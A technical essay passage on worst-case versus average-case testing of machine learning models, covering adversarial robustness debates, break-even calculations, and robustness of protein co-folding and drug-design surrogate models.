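A test with no failures still limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This drops to 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3$, so zero failures in $n$ trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/n$. After a million trials without a failure, the tester can claim a rate below three in a million, which is 3,000 times the real rate of one in a billion. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials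 without a failure. A rate that low matters more for heavily used systems, since a program that handles a hundred inputs a day would fail about once in 27,000 years, while one that handles a billion a day would fail about once a day.

A search can find rare failures much sooner than random testing. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) described two searches for agents that learn by trial and error. One adjusted the agent's situation directly to lower its expected reward. The other used a second model that learned from experience which situations were most likely to make the agent fail, and focused testing on those. In minutes, the searches found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely. Some of the agents had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze, and on average they did as well as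 people. Random sampling almost never produced a maze that gave them serious trouble, but the search found mazes where they nearly always failed.

The obvious objection is that a search finds a failure without measuring how often it will happen. It gives the same result for a system that fails once in a billion runs as for one that fails once in $10^{100}$. One reply is to examine the failure to see whether it could plausibly occur in practice. The researchers removed many walls from the mazes where the agents failed, and the agents still failed, so the failures didn't depend on an unusual arrangement of corridors. They occurred in simple mazes that somebody might well build.

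Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed a more systematic check for images. It measures the risk of error under random noise that leans towards the damaging direction. A factor $\kappa$ sets how strongly the noise leans, from having no preferred direction to following the attack. If a slight lean causes errors, the attack has exposed a weakness that ordinary noise might also hit, but this is unlikely if errors appear only when the noise points almost exactly in the attack's direction. In Rossolini's experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the success of some attacks reflected robustness to random changes, while the success of others did not.

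### How much a failed search proves

The guide also draws a stronger conclusion. If a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and can't, it says, this is strong evidence against misbehaviour from "any unforeseen randomness". Written out, the argument is:

1. A search over a perturbation set found no failure.
2. If the set contained a failure, the search would probably have found it.
3. Whatever happens in use will lie inside the set.
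4. So the system will probably not fail in use.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the search is better. If a search has probability $s$ of finding a failure when one exists, then finding none multiplies the odds that there is no failure by $1/(1-s)$. Someone who was 50% confident that there was no failure would become 95% confident if $s=0.95$, but only 56% confident if $s=0.2$.

For neural networks, $s$ has often been low. Kohli and colleagues noted that many models that looked robust under weak searches had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) set up cases where they knew that some input would make a language model produce toxic text, and the best text searches of the time failed to find it. A developer can estimate $s$ the same way, by planting known failures and counting how many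 the search finds.

Even a perfect worst-case search finds only the errors caused by the changes it covers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested a network for handwritten digits that had withstood every published search within its limit, which let each pixel change by up to 30% of the brightness range. They drew a straight line across each image at a random angle, without optimising the line or using any knowledge of the network. It took a median of six tries to produce an error, so about one line in nine was enough for a typical image. When they instead searched for damaging changes to the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, accuracy fell to 0%.

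So the guide's conclusion holds for unforeseen randomness inside the set, but a stray pen stroke was outside it. According to the guide, robustness to small numerical changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic ones, but a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The second claim is right about attackers, who can always use the small change if nothing better is available. It doesn't hold for random changes, which rarely fooled the image classifier of Wang and colleagues even though the worst small change always did.

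The argument also assumes a system that withstands the search on every input, but published scores are averages over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* compares this use of averages with research on whether outsiders can tell that a person's record was in a model's training data. Early studies of such attacks understated the risk by reporting average success, and later ones focused on the unusual records that were easiest to identify.

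### The objection that the tests match no real threat

Gilmer and colleagues wrote their paper against a particular body of work: defences against small changes to correctly classified inputs, which researchers had justified as security. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A defence improves security only if it blocks something attackers would otherwise do.
2. Well over fifty papers assume an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only by a small numerical amount.
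3. No known attacker works under those restrictions.
4. Many of the defences raise the error rate on unaltered inputs.
5. So these papers haven't shown that their defences improve security, and some defences probably reduce it.

Most of the paper supports the claim about attackers. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket can spray the licence plate with something that overexposes the photograph, so that even a person reviewing it can't read the plate. In all these cases the attacker has far more freedom than the papers allow. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need a change that people can't detect, and found no compelling example.

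Their *test set attack* illustrates a drawback of the defences. The attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which takes $1/e$ attempts on average for an error rate of $e$. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, an ordinary network was right on 87.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and one adversarially trained to resist attacks was right on 72.4%. The attack would therefore need an average of about eight attempts against the ordinary network and fewer than four against the adversarially trained one.

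If there is no attacker, every user carries out the test set attack by accident through normal use. The objection about ordinary error is therefore at least as serious for unintended changes as for the security claims it was raised against.

This objection applies to worst-case training, however, because a worst-case test takes computing time but doesn't change the model's accuracy. The effect of worst-case training on accuracy also varies a lot. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) trained models on generated scenes that a search had selected for difficulty. On a pose-estimation task, this reduced the worst error by 35 cm compared with training on randomly drawn scenes, but raised the median error by 1.1 cm. The method had the lowest average worst-case error on all four tasks. On one of them, estimating the orientation of surfaces, its advantage over three rival methods may have been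 due to chance, because one of the five training runs ended with a worst error of 44 degrees while the other four stayed below 29.

Other evidence supports the sceptics. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) shows, in a simplified theoretical model and on synthetic data, that training against small worst-case changes can reduce robustness to distribution shift. Whether this happens depends on how easily the classes can be told apart and how strongly an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. This would be a bad trade-off for a developer who expects no attackers, because distribution shift is the danger they face.

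Gilmer and colleagues wrote that errors found by a search "are still just errors" and are worth removing if possible. They advised researchers looking for such errors to present the work as a contribution to machine learning, and to test models on kinds of changes that the developers had kept out of training. Their paper explicitly limits its criticism to work motivated by security, so it doesn't contradict the guide's case for worst-case testing.

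Still, their complaint about the perturbation set applies here, because small numerical changes don't obviously resemble accidents any more than they resemble attacks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, makes the same point using rain, fog and objects that people have modified as examples. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", extends the criticism to defences that come with a mathematical proof, and argues that current research on them may even harm security. The sensible response is to search for the worst case over a better set of changes, such as camera angles or rewordings. None of these papers gives a reason to replace the worst case with an average.

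### The objection that only likely changes matter

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives such a reason, from the philosophical theory of knowledge:

1. A model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
2. People know something only if their belief is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong.
3. An error could easily have happened only if it was likely enough in the setting where people use the model.
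4. So a model must withstand the changes that are likely enough in its setting, and trust doesn't require it to withstand the others.

In a well-known example, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts. The driver correctly believes that it is a barn but doesn't know that it is, because most of the nearby "barns" are fakes that would have produced the same belief. In ordinary countryside, the same driver with the same eyesight does know, because nobody has put up fake barns there, even though someone could. Vandenburgh concludes that what matters about a model is whether it operates in a place where damaging inputs are likely. An organisation can also make such inputs less likely by controlling who has access to the inputs, without changing the model.

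High average accuracy is not enough on its own. Vandenburgh compares a model that is usually right for the wrong reasons to a court that holds a bus company liable for a crash only because the company runs 80% of the city's buses. The verdict would probably be correct, but the court wouldn't know that it was. A model also has to be right in similar situations, and similarity here depends on the situation rather than on the distance between pixels. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, most of the pixels in an X-ray may change, though the situation is nearly the same.

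Another part of the argument is that people also fail worst-case tests. A determined trickster could disguise a mule as a zebra and fool visitors to a zoo, but nobody concludes that the visitors can't recognise zebras. If people can know that an animal is a zebra by looking at it, even though such tricks are possible, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

One reply is that people make different mistakes, while copies of a model make the same one. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm on their worst days. *Science of Safe AI* notes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles that all choose an unsafe action because of a shared fault.

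A more technical problem is how to count possibilities. *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes projects that could fail in perhaps a hundred ways, each rather implausible. If each failure has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%, yet a rule that ignores every possibility below 2% would ignore all hundred. Vandenburgh could answer that the threshold should apply to the total probability of error, given the model's output. That repairs the argument, but it makes the safety condition very close to probabilistic robustness with a tolerance, and applying it requires knowing the probabilities.

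Usually nobody does, as Wang and colleagues point out, although they agree with Vandenburgh that the worst-case standard is too pessimistic for random changes. The $3/n$ rule adds to the difficulty, because a developer who has run 10,000 trials without an error can't tell whether the probability of an error is one in 5,000 or one in 5 billion.

According to the Alignment Forum post, cryptographers deal with this kind of ignorance by assuming the worst. They design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works under any milder one. Several commenters on the post doubted that the strategy transfers to machine learning. No learning method does well in every possible world, so a developer who assumes the worst about everything will find no model acceptable. One commenter suggested aiming for low *regret* instead, meaning the model should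 never do much worse than the best available alternative. Another option, which developers follow in practice when they choose a perturbation set, is to assume the worst about one part of the problem, such as the lighting, and rely on data for the rest.

### The break-even share

Goodfellow offers a compromise in a subsection of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues that sets out his own view. He thought it usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He recommended that developers estimate how often each condition will occur and choose the model with the best overall accuracy.

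Let $q$ be the share of inputs that arrive with the worst-case change, and assume the others arrive unaltered. Compared with an ordinary model, a robust model has an accuracy that is $c$ points lower on unaltered inputs and $g$ points higher in the worst case. Switching to the robust model loses $(1-q)c$ points and gains $qg$. The two are equal when

$$q^*=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Above this share the robust model is better overall, and below it the ordinary one is.

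Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained three networks on ImageNet. They trained the first normally and the second on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images. For the third, they used adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains on the same kind of mixture but adds a penalty when the network gives different scores to an image and its altered copy. Against the strongest attack they used, which changed each pixel by up to 16/255, accuracy was 0.7% for the normally trained network, 3.9% for the second and 27.9% for the ALP network. The ALP network was right on about 72% of unaltered images, slightly fewer than the normally trained network.

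From this comparison, Gilmer and colleagues report a break-even share of 7.1%, meaning that ALP is worth using if attackers alter more than about one image in fourteen. ALP's worst-case gain is $27.9-0.7=27.2$ points, so a share of 7.1% implies that it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2.1 points. The network trained on the plain mixture is not the best choice at any share.

This calculation depends heavily on how thoroughly the attack searches. The attacks of Kannan and colleagues took at most ten steps. Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) ran a standard attack for up to 1,000 steps and reduced the accuracy of an ALP network to 0.6%. The undefended network scored 0.7%, so no share of attacks would justify the defence. Even if a longer search reduced the undefended network to zero, the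 break-even share would be 78%. Engstrom and colleagues tested the models released with the code, and Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 7.1% figure therefore illustrates the method well, but it is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy ALP.

### When chance picks the change

When there is an attacker, $q$ clearly means how often the attacker turns up, because an attacker who does turn up will use the most damaging change available. Rain is not chosen to do damage, so if it rains on 7.1% of a camera's images, the camera doesn't meet the worst possible rain in all of those rainy images.

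Figures from Wang and colleagues allow the same calculation for several kinds of change. The table shows the accuracy of their two CIFAR-10 networks on all test images, assuming that the same limit on pixel changes applied to both. "Learned noise" is damaging noise that they trained a small network to produce. The last column gives the share of inputs that would have to undergo the change before adversarial training brought a net benefit.

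| Change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 72.4% | |
| Uniform noise | 85.3% | 72.3% | none |
| Learned noise | 66.9% | 69.2% | 87% |
| Worst change found | 0.0% | 37.3% | 29% |

Adversarial training is reasonable if attackers alter a third of the images. If the only danger is uniform noise, it is a mistake however many images contain the noise, because the ordinary network is more accurate both with and without it. With learned noise, the ordinary network is still more accurate overall unless nearly all images contain it. For this pair of networks, the sceptics are right about small pixel changes that arise by chance.

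The Alignment Forum post argues that if something is actively selecting harmful inputs, their rarity among possible inputs is not a good reason to think things will probably be fine. That reasoning is sound when nothing is selecting them, because the risk is then the proportion of harmful inputs among those that occur.

But random changes can come much closer to the worst case than they do in this table when only a few changes are possible. If a dial has 20 equally common settings and one makes the model fail, the worst case occurs 5% of the time, and it may persist for months if somebody leaves the dial there. A program can also select for large errors without any hostile intent. If it scores a million candidates and keeps the highest scorer, it will tend to pick one that the model scored far too high.

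### Unequal and irreversible harm

The break-even formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an error in the worst case does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the gain counts $k$ times over:

$$q^*=\frac{c}{c+kg}.$$

With the 2018 figures and $k=100$, the share drops from 7.1% to 0.08%, or about one input in 1,300. A large enough $k$ will justify almost any defence, so the estimate of $k$ needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of $q$. The errors a search finds may not be the harmful ones, because a search usually maximises the model's loss rather than the damage done. A spam filter does more damage by discarding an important email than by letting an advertisement through, but its loss may be the same in both cases.

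In the pose-estimation result, the worst error fell by 35 cm and the median error rose by 1.1 cm. If the median error stands for ordinary scenes and the worst error for rare bad ones, average error falls only when bad scenes make up more than about 3% of uses. No system will meet the single worst scene that a search can find that often, so by this measure the change makes things worse. But centimetres of error are a bad measure of harm. A robot arm with a few centimetres of clearance is no less safe with an extra 1.1 cm of error, while an extra 35 cm may make it hit somebody.

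Irreversible harm raises a different problem, because later successes can't make up for it. The relevant quantity is the probability of getting through all $N$ uses without a failure, which is $(1-p)^N$. A system that fails on average once in a billion uses has a 37% chance of completing a billion uses without failing. Kohli and colleagues argue for this reason that very small failure probabilities can be unacceptable where a single mistake has large consequences. Jin and Lee (*Position*, 2025) object to one-off robustness tests because environments keep changing, and want systems that get better at handling rare events through repeated exposure. That seems right for failures people can recover from, but it doesn't help when nobody survives the failure to learn from it.

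Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop worried that exaggerated worst-case scenarios could produce systems so cautious that they are less safe. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner will soon remove the battery, even if the alarm never misses a fire. The cost $c$ should include the harm from overcautious behaviour, which a test set of ordinary inputs may not reveal.

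### Conditions for each argument

A developer can often tell from the expected number of uses whether random trials are enough. If people will use a system $N$ times and the developer wants fewer than one failure on average, the failure rate has to be below $1/N$, which takes about $3N$ trials without a failure to show. For a program that will run 10,000 times and whose mistakes are easy to correct, 30,000 trials drawn from realistic conditions are sufficient, and Vandenburgh's standard is good enough. The guide's argument for a search applies when a program will run a billion times, because nobody can carry out three billion trials.

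The search must then cover changes that the system could plausibly meet, and it must be able to find failures that the testers planted. If it finds a new failure, the developer learns about it without reducing the model's accuracy and can examine it to judge whether it is likely. If it finds nothing, the developer can be more confident only about the set of changes that the search covered.

To justify choosing a less accurate model because it does better in the worst case, the developer also needs to estimate how often something close to the worst case will occur and how much worse the resulting errors are. The choice is justified only if $qkg$ exceeds $(1-q)c$. This is generally not true for small pixel changes when no attacker is expected, but it can easily be true for a short list of realistic conditions, each of which will certainly occur somewhere.

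## Drug design: wrong predictions and searches that find them

Inputs close to the worst case can be common in drug design even though nobody expects an attacker, because chemists use models to choose a few molecules from millions, which favours the ones that a model scores too highly. Many small changes to a molecule alter its properties, so a model can also fail when its prediction stays the same, and ordinary robustness tests can't detect this failure.

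### Predicting how a drug binds

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a pocket called the *binding site*. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, and there are 20 kinds of amino acid. Chemists call the small molecule a *ligand*, and its position and orientation in the pocket a *pose*. They usually count a predicted pose as correct if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms' predicted and measured positions is less than 2 ångströms (Å). A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

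*Co-folding models* predict the folded protein and the bound ligand together. The user enters the protein's amino-acid sequence and a description of the ligand. The program looks up related proteins in databases and starts with the atoms in random positions. A neural network trained on experimental structures then moves the atoms step by step until they form a plausible complex. The best-known co-folding model, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, found the correct pose for about 81% of complexes on a standard test, compared with 38% for the best earlier deep learning method. When users specified the binding site, its success rate rose to 93%, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina. Vina is a *docking* program, which tries many poses in a given protein structure and scores each with an approximate physical formula.

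A model could get these results by learning the forces between atoms or by memorizing which kinds of pocket hold which kinds of ligand. A test set that resembles the training data can't distinguish the two explanations. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried to distinguish them by altering proteins and ligands so that the physically correct answer would change. They tested AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

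### Pockets that should no longer bind

Their main example was CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division, bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail, which several positively charged amino acids hold in place. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touched the ATP, in three different ways:

1. *Removal* turned all 11 into glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the features that had held the ligand disappeared.
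2. *Packing* turned them into phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily, so that they filled the pocket.
3. *Inversion* replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They also altered ligands, attaching methyl groups to a glucose molecule bound to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. This made the glucose bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In another test, they replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. To check their expectations, they simulated the atoms' movements under approximate physical forces and recorded how often each ligand was bound.

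| Test | Ligand bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% | All roughly correct, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| Removal | 42% | All keep ATP in the same binding mode |
| Packing | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold keep ATP inside the site; the others shift it but still favour the site |
| Inversion | 0% | All keep ATP in the original site |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Chai-1 expels it; the others hardly move it |
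| Glucose with every alcohol group methylated | 0% | Chai-1 expels it; AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold leave it near the pocket; Boltz-1 leaves it close to its original place |
| ATP with a tail of charge +3 | 0% | AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 move it partly out; the others hardly move it |

The packing and inversion tests give the clearest evidence against the models. Several of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The removal test gives much weaker evidence. Glycine leaves the pocket open and ATP can still attach to the protein's backbone, so a model that leaves ATP in place may well be right. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding correctly to the first methyl group, but their simulation casts doubt on this, because the ligand was still bound 81% of the time at that point. Chai-1 seems too sensitive to methyl groups and not sensitive enough to charge.

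CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the three mutation tests on the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that wasn't. Three of the models predicted the right pose in the unaltered protein and almost the same pose after each of the three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicted the wrong pose even in the unaltered protein.

The largest test applied the three changes to 285 complexes and used only AlphaFold3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% had the correct pose before any change. After the changes, 42 to 52% still had that pose, depending on the change, so AlphaFold3 kept more than half of the poses it had originally got right. The simulations covered only a few systems, so some of the poses kept after removal may be correct. Neither the protein's family nor the number of similar training examples explained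 which complexes failed.

Masters and colleagues call these changes adversarial examples, but they designed them from physical principles rather than searching for the most damaging ones. Those principles gave them a good idea of the right answer, which a search doesn't provide. The failures aren't rare, since three simple recipes produced them in a large share of complexes. No drug project will encounter a protein with its whole pocket replaced, but a chemist might propose a ligand that lacks some essential interaction and still get a confident, familiar-looking pose.

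Part of the cause is the models' input. A database search still returns the same related proteins after 11 mutations, so much of the input doesn't change. *Boltz-1 as a force field* identifies another cause, which is that the network encodes the distances between atoms in a way that makes energies hard to learn. A revised encoding improved this significantly. Newer versions of Boltz also apply simple physical rules while generating a structure, such as a force that pushes overlapping atoms apart, as *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains. These rules should prevent impossible overlaps, but they don't determine whether the ligand would bind. A co-folding model always places the ligand somewhere, so only a low confidence score can indicate that it doesn't bind.

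### Searches for damaging mutations

Earlier researchers had looked for the opposite failure, a prediction that changes too much. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, ran a worst-case search on RoseTTAFold, which predicts a protein's shape without a ligand. For a sequence $S$ with predicted structure $A(S)$, they looked for a similar sequence $S'$ that solves

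$$\max_{S'}\ D_{\text{str}}\big(A(S),A(S')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{seq}}(S,S')\le 20.$$

The sequence distance comes from BLOSUM62, a table of how readily evolution exchanges one amino acid for another. Changing leucine to the similar isoleucine adds 2 units to the distance, and changing it to the very different aspartate adds 8. A first attempt measured the structural difference by the atoms' coordinates, but the search often found changes that only rotated the whole protein. Jha and colleagues therefore compared the distances between pairs of amino acids, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

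Changing only five amino acids shifted the predicted structures by between 0.119 and 34.162 Å. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) tested AlphaFold on 111 proteins related to COVID-19 under the same limits. The altered predictions averaged about 34% similarity to the originals, where identical structures score 100%.

These results count as errors only if the real proteins would have kept their shape. Similar sequences usually fold alike, and two proteins that share half their amino acids typically align to within about 1 Å. But Jha and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in which a tiny change alters the entire fold, and a search for the largest shift would find them. Ramanathan and Jha, in *Adversarial Attacks against AI-driven Experimental Peptide Design Workflows*, concede that a large predicted change may mean that either the model or the protein is fragile, and that an experiment is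 needed to determine which.

The searches may still help identify unreliable predictions. Jha and colleagues found a correlation of 0.917 in magnitude between their robustness measure and the model's error on the unaltered protein, compared with 0.869 for a program built to estimate such errors. So if a few mutations can greatly change a prediction, the original prediction deserves less trust, whatever the mutated protein's real structure.

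### Mutations with known effects

In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) used mutations whose effects laboratories had already measured, so the correct answers were known. They collected 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a version with one changed amino acid. Repeated experiments on the same protein give slightly different structures, so they required at least five structures of each normal protein and divided the mutation's effect by this ordinary variation. A ratio of 1 means the mutation has no visible effect. The average ratio was about 2 at the mutated position and fell to nearly 1 beyond 12 to 15 Å from it.

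AlphaFold3's predicted ratios had a correlation of about 0.55 with the measured ones. For the mutations that deformed the protein most, exceeding ordinary variation by over five standard deviations, the correlation was only about 0.2. Boltz-2 gave similar results, and keeping only AlphaFold3's most confident predictions didn't help.

Correlations tend to weaken whenever researchers restrict them to a narrow range of cases, which could explain some of the drop. It can't easily explain all of it, because another quantity kept its correlation in the same subset. This was the change in how much of the protein near the mutation is exposed to water, which correlated with the deformation at about 0.6 throughout. (It can't replace AlphaFold3, since nobody can calculate it without already knowing the mutated structure.)

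This is probably the best evidence on how structure predictors handle unintended changes, because both the mutations and the answers are real. The average result looks decent mainly because most single mutations have very little effect. AlphaFold3 is least reliable for the mutations researchers would most want to know about.

### What the models are good for

Co-folding has nevertheless done well on new ligands. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested predictions against unpublished structures from their own search for drugs against Mac1, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Of 551 ligands, 489 had structures clear enough to compare. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, Boltz-2 predicted 53%, and the docking program DOCK3.7 predicted 40%. Up to 326 earlier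 Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training ended, which may have helped the models. But AlphaFold3 was no more accurate on ligands that resembled its training examples than on others.

The models often predicted the ligand's pose correctly but got the protein's structure wrong. In 20 of the experimental structures, a loop of the protein had moved by about 8 Å to make room for the ligand, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these movements. It also predicted only 4 of 19 flips in the protein's backbone. This agrees with Masters and colleagues' finding that a model can predict a correct pose without getting the physics right.

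All the Mac1 ligands were known to bind, so the models only had to predict where. Kim and colleagues also tested whether co-folding could predict which molecules bind at all. They used 2,340 molecules that docking programs had selected for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. AlphaFold3's confidence score separated binders from non-binders with an AUROC of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.46, where random guessing would give 0.5. The docking score reached 0.79, 0.77 and about 0.71. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting binding strength, did better than docking on the first protein, worse on the second and equally well on the third. Kim and colleagues caution that docking had selected these molecules, which may have given docking an advantage.

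Results are also worse for less familiar proteins. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested a version of Boltz on 253 complexes of GPCRs (a large class of drug targets) from families absent from its training data. Only 37% of its top-ranked poses were correct, even with a more lenient limit of 2.5 Å. In 84 cases Boltz found the right pocket but the wrong pose, and physics-based docking recovered a correct pose in 45 of them. The comparison somewhat favors docking, which was allowed five poses per complex while Boltz was allowed one. Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.

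*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) offers a reasonable interpretation of this mixed record. Hasyim sampled the full range of structures that Boltz-2 can generate, including very rare ones, and compared them with experiments. The model reproduced real changes of shape but was biased towards the frozen, crystal-like states near its training data. It had apparently learned some physics but also memorised a good deal.

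### When a small change should change the answer

The usual robustness requirement can be wrong for potency, the strength of a drug's effect on its target. Chemists generally assume that similar molecules behave similarly. An exception is an *activity cliff*, a pair of nearly identical molecules with very different potency. *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* describes cases where replacing one atom changes binding strength by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand.

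A model that hardly reacts to small changes must be wrong about such a pair. Let $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ be the true potencies of the two molecules in log units, where one unit is a factor of ten, and let $g$ be the gap between them. If the model's two predictions differ by at most $\alpha$, then its two errors must add up to at least $g-\alpha$, so

$$\max\big(|h(x)-f(x)|,\ |h(x')-f(x')|\big)\ \ge\ \frac{g-\alpha}{2}.$$

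If two similar molecules differ a thousandfold in potency and a model predicts the same potency for both, at least one prediction is off by 1.5 log units or more (a factor of about 30). Better training cannot avoid this error as long as the model is required to give both molecules the same prediction. A worst-case test for molecules therefore has to compare each prediction with the changed molecule's own potency rather than the original's, and someone has to measure that potency.

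Cliffs are common: across 30 target proteins, between 7% and 52% of the molecules were in at least one cliff pair, according to van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*. They counted two molecules as a cliff pair if they were more than 90% similar by at least one of three measures and differed at least tenfold in potency. They trained 24 kinds of model for each target, and the models generally made larger errors on cliff molecules. Simple methods that used hand-designed chemical features did better on these molecules than neural networks that learned from the raw structure, though that comparison is now four years old.

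For the best method, a support vector machine, the typical error averaged only 0.09 log units higher on cliff molecules than on all molecules. The gap reached 0.39 for the protein JAK1, but only about ten of the 126 molecules in that test set were on cliffs, so chance may explain much of it. When there were more than about 1,000 training molecules, the methods that did well overall also did well on cliffs. A developer with a small dataset therefore needs a separate cliff test, but one with plenty of data may not.

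Later work has reported high accuracy at predicting activity cliffs. However, *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles* reports that predictions based on chemical structure have low or moderate accuracy at best when no information leaks from the training set into the test set.

### Choosing designs with a surrogate model

An error on one molecule in a million hardly matters to someone who picks molecules at random, but it can ruin the work of someone who uses the model to choose. A *surrogate model* is a learned model that stands in for a costly experiment when researchers rank candidate designs. A typical project goes as follows:

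1. Researchers gather designs $x_i$ that laboratories have already tested, with their measured values $y_i$.
2. They train a surrogate $h$ to predict the values, usually by minimising the mean squared error.
3. They start from a good known design and change it repeatedly in the direction that raises the prediction, $x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla h(x_t)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. With a fixed catalogue of molecules, they score every entry and keep the top ones.
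4. They make the winning designs and test them.

The third step is almost the same calculation as projected gradient descent, the standard search for damaging changes to an image, except that it increases the predicted value instead of the loss. The predicted value is the true value plus the surrogate's error, so the search can raise it by increasing the error without improving the design. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this "objective hacking" in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. "Offline" means that the researchers can't run new experiments during the search, so they have no new data to correct the surrogate's errors.

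### How selection inflates the winning score

The effect doesn't require a clever search. Suppose a million candidate molecules all have the same true potency, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that every error is below $t\sigma$ is

$$\Phi(t)^{1{,}000{,}000},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals one half at $t=4.83$, and the average of the largest error is slightly higher, at $4.86\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 log units, the winner's predicted potency is about 2.4 log units too high, so the molecule looks some 270 times as potent as it is. An error of 0.5 is quite good for such a model. In the tests of van Tilborg and colleagues, the simpler methods had typical errors between 0.41 and 1.35.

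A million candidates is a modest number. *Docking-score landscapes shape active-learning performance across Vina, Glide, and SILCS* describes a search through 1.3 million compounds that a single supplier had in stock, although the surrogate there predicted docking scores, which only roughly predict binding. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, chemists can now order close to 100 billion molecules, and they typically examine the top 0.01% of a docking screen or less. With 100 billion equally good candidates, the largest error would average about $6.8\sigma$, or 3.4 log units. Making the catalogue 100,000 times larger therefore adds only one log unit of inflation.

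The case where all candidates are equally good is extreme, because only error determines their ranking. Suppose instead that true potencies vary with a standard deviation of 1 log unit. The winning score is then about 5.44 log units above the average molecule, of which 4.35 are real and 1.09 are error. The score is still too high, but the molecule is an excellent choice. This may be why larger catalogues help in practice. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports that a screen of 2.6 billion molecules produced better scores, a higher hit rate among the top scorers and more potent ligands than a screen of 7 million, although laboratories tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen.

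Rare, very large errors are a more serious problem. Suppose that for 100 of the million molecules, the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.5. The root-mean-square error over the whole catalogue rises only from 0.500 to 0.502. A random test set of 1,000 molecules would probably contain none of the 100, so the surrogate would pass an ordinary test. But about 14 of the 100 will score higher than any of the other 999,900, and their true potency will be close to average. A chemist who makes the top ten will probably get ten failures. An average-case test misses this because it weights molecules by how often they occur in the catalogue, while the chemist makes only those at the top of the ranking.

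Real errors also tend to be correlated among similar molecules, so the top of a list can contain many molecules with the same error. In the docking campaigns that Kim and colleagues analysed, hit rates levelled off at 40 to 50% among the highest-ranked molecules even as scores improved, as one would expect if scoring errors accounted for many of the best scores.

### What happens to a docking score

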